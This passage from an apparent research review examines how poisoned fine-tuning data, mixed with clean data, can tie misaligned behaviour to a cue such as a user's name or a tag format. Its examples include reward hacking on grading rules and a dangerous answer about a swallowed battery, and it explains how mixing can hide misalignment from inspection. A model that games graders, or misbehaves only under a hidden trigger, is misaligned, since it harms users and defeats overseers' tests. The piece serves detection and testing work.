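An experiment with old bird names produced a similar result without subliminal learning. Each poisoned example was a request for a bird species on behalf of Michael, answered with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. In earlier work, training GPT-4.1 on such answers had led it to talk like someone from the 19th century. The clean examples were requests on behalf of other people, answered with bird names from the same book that are still in use.

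With 600 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to 8.1% of Michael's questions on other subjects. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%, with little change for other users. The language model that judged the answers was lenient. People checked 220 answers from a second model, Gemma-3-4b, that the judge had counted as 19th-century, and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5%. The increase is still far too large for this leniency to explain, because even the old-fashioned fragments appeared only in answers to Michael.

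The third case involves misconduct and a training set about the size of the developer's. Clarke and colleagues used small tasks in which the assistant exploits the grading rule. In one, the task is to define "genetic algorithm", with a higher score for a higher proportion of technical words, and the assistant answers with just a string of technical words. Each of these poisoned examples had a system prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to confine the misconduct to prompts that request it. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to other tasks from the same collection, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

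Every training set had 970 examples, so each clean example replaced a poisoned one. The table shows misaligned answers to 56 general questions.

| Training data | With the grading-script prompt | With the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| All poisoned | 6.7% | 3.2–5.9% |
| 20% poisoned | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| 27% poisoned | 15.7% | 3.7% |

With a fifth of the bad examples, the model was more than twice as misaligned. In one answer, it told someone whose niece might have swallowed a button battery that there was no need to call anyone. At the 20% share, the misalignment rate was 9.5% under a similar system prompt that the model had never seen and that didn't mention a grading script, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

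The researchers reported each run at the epoch with the most misalignment, which inflates the rates a little. Models trained only on clean data reached 5.4% under the same rule, which is close to the 6.7% for purely poisoned data but well below the 15.7%. The 15.7% is still a modest rate, and it comes from three runs per setting on one small model.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model to explain why harmless examples would strengthen a harmful lesson. Its two features are the task (continuing a list of numbers), with weight t, and the cue (the name Michael), with weight u. The predicted strength of the trait is t + u when both are present, t for the task alone and u for the cue alone.

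The data contain n_p poisoned examples, which have both features and show the trait, and n_c clean ones, which have the task but neither the cue nor the trait. Ridge regression also penalizes large weights, which here stands for the tendency of a fine-tuned model to stay near the original. The penalty has the same effect as adding some imaginary examples without the trait: a of them with only the task and c with only the cue. Training then minimizes

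n_p·(1 − t − u)² + (a + q·n_c)·t² + c·u²

where q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the task, to 1, for clean data that match it exactly. Setting the derivatives with respect to t and u to zero gives

(a + q·n_c)·t = c·u

because both sides equal n_p·(1 − t − u). Solving for the weight on the cue gives

u = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The important assumption is that a is much smaller than c. The task takes up most of the prompt and determines the whole format of the answer, while the cue is one word. Because the task is such a large feature, a small weight on it is enough to change the output, and the penalty has little effect on a weight that small. The table uses the paper's illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matched clean data.

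| Clean examples | Weight on the task (t) | Weight on the cue (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

With no clean data, nearly all the weight goes to the task. An ordinary question from Michael contains the cue but doesn't ask for a list of numbers, so the trait doesn't appear. Each clean example is evidence that the task can occur without the trait, which lowers t, the weight on the task. That leaves only the cue to account for the trait in the poisoned examples.

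Adding any amount of unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves the first row unchanged. When the total number of examples is fixed, u rises and then falls as the poisoned share grows, because the clean examples eventually run out. Both predictions match the German experiment. The model omits the optimizer and batch size, and it doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without clean ones, as when Gemma-3-4b learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

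### What the effect depends on

German answers appear only if something distinguishes the poisoned prompts from the clean ones and there are enough poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tried. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, but 500 produced some German answers. Training with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive optimizer produced no German answers.

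The clean data usually have to resemble the poisoned data. General instruction data alone produced no German answers to Michael and almost no 19th-century answers. The reward-hacking experiment was less clear. Poisoned data alone gave a misalignment rate of 6.7%. With 20% poisoned data, the rate was 15.7% with the original clean examples, 9.7% with Alpaca, 8.8% with coding instructions, 7.6% with science and logic questions and 6.0% with school mathematics. Alpaca consists of short everyday requests, much like the reward-hacking tasks, so it may have supplied some of the contrast. With so few runs, a difference of 3 points could also be due to chance.

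Once a mixture contains some matching clean data, unrelated data weaken the effect but do not necessarily remove it. Replacing half of the clean number lists with Alpaca prompts lowered the German rate from 33.6% to 28.4% when the original model wrote the answers, and to 10.4% when the answers were Alpaca's own.

Mixing in unrelated data can hide misbehaviour more easily than it can strengthen it. In a further experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned on every prompt. When they added a cue to the risky examples and mixed in general instruction data, the model was misaligned only when the cue was present.

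### Results that don't fit the pattern

Mixing doesn't always eliminate misaligned answers to ordinary questions. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad financial, medical or sports advice, with and without conversations from UltraChat, a large public chat dataset. Misaligned answers to the standard questions persisted when UltraChat was added, though they became slightly less frequent for some subjects. Misalignment varied much more with the subject than with mixing, and was worst for financial advice and mildest for medical advice. They don't give the mixing ratio for this experiment, so the misalignment could have persisted because they added too little UltraChat.

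That paper is mainly about a way to work out what a model was fine-tuned on by comparing its internal state with the original's on unrelated web text. An AI agent that could see the differences identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. Without seeing the differences, it did so for at most 39%, even with ten times as many chances to question the model.

When models were trained on 40,000 documents about invented facts, adding a tenth as much ordinary web text made the traces of this training much fainter. In a small Llama model the traces disappeared, though the model also learned the facts less well. Mixing in UltraChat made the traces of training on bad advice fainter but did not remove them. Mixing can therefore make it harder to detect what a model has learned from bad data, both by inspecting the model and by questioning it.

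*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) challenges the idea that misbehaviour becomes tied to a cue only when the training set includes good data. Saxena trained three models on only 1,247 pieces of bad medical advice. Each prompt asked the model to put its response between start and end tags. The table shows misaligned answers to the standard questions.

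| Model | Without the tag request | With the tag request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Adding good medical answers without the tags hardly changed the results. Saxena's conclusion that mixing plays no part in confining the misconduct goes too far, because he lists only 423 good examples, which would be about a quarter of the combined set, while Clarke's strongest mixtures were mostly clean data. But the experiment shows that a model can seem well behaved on ordinary questions even when its fine-tuning set contains no good data.

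When the tag request was reworded, Qwen still gave misaligned answers 10% to 11% of the time, down from 21.8%, so the cue wasn't tied to one exact phrase. The separation was weaker with bad financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned without any tags. Saxena attributes this to ideas such as risk and investment, which appear in so much general knowledge that they are hard to confine.

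His results seem to conflict with Clarke's, in which cue-marked bad data had little effect until clean data was added. The regression suggests one way to reconcile them. A request for tags changes the form of every answer, so it is a much larger feature than a name, and the penalty would shrink its weight less. The cue could then carry more of the weight from the start. Nobody has tested this, and the bad data also differ: openly dangerous medical advice is a much stronger training signal than a list of numbers.

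### Testing a model after mixing

The most useful precaution is to ask the standard questions in the format of the task data. For example, testers could ask the database assistant how to make a quick buck with the product's system prompt and table descriptions in place, then ask again and request the answer as a comment in a query. They should also try looser variations on the format, since approximate cues triggered misbehaviour in all three studies that tried them. The original model should get the same prompts, because an odd format can change its answers too.

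The number of answers sampled limits what such a test can detect. If a fraction p of answers is misaligned, the chance of seeing at least one in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires about 3/p answers. That is about 14 answers at a rate of 22%, but about 730 at the 0.41% left after 10,000 good examples, and every one of those answers must be to a prompt with the right cue.

Tests should also cover the settings in which people will use the model. *Conditional misalignment* describes an Anthropic experiment in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model acted as an agent.

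A developer has to test the model trained on the final mixture, because good behaviour from a model trained only on a suspicious batch of data doesn't show that the batch is safe to mix in. In the reward-hacking experiment, the model trained only on poisoned data would nearly have passed a check for good behaviour, even with the cue.

It may also help to standardize templates and other features that reveal which source an example came from before mixing the data. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but haven't tried it. In their regression, a clean example that included the cue would push down the weight on the cue as well as the weight on the task. Rewriting safety examples in the task's format, which Eiras and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would have the same advantage.

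The data still needs checking. A thousand queries are few enough to run through a security scanner and read by hand, and correcting the 200 flawed ones would do more good than mixing in any amount of chat data to offset them. If the developer finds the problem only after training, Wang's comparison of secure code with health advice suggests that fine-tuning on corrected queries repairs the model better than fine-tuning on unrelated good examples.

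### Task data with no bad content

The cues alone rarely produce misaligned answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, models trained on secure code gave almost none, even when the prompt resembled insecure training data. A developer whose training examples are all sound therefore has little reason to worry about hidden misalignment.

Training data with a legitimate purpose can still cause misalignment in some contexts. In one dataset, users asked for insecure code to teach a class, and the assistant supplied it. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data looked aligned on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3%. Training data for a security product could easily contain similar examples.

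Harmless data can also raise misalignment scores. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and somewhat misaligned after five to ten updates on harmless text written by people. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar effect with odd but harmless data, and Bakman and colleagues showed that a model trained on correct advice can apply it in situations where it is wrong. *Selective Generalization* reports that alignment data often fixed behaviour only in the situations they covered.

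The regression applies to any trait, and harmless task data teach one such trait, readiness to comply. Refusals in an ordinary chat format could then act as the clean examples and tie that readiness to the product's prompt, much as in Eiras and colleagues' "obedient agent" experiments. Testing should therefore also include harmful requests in the product's format.
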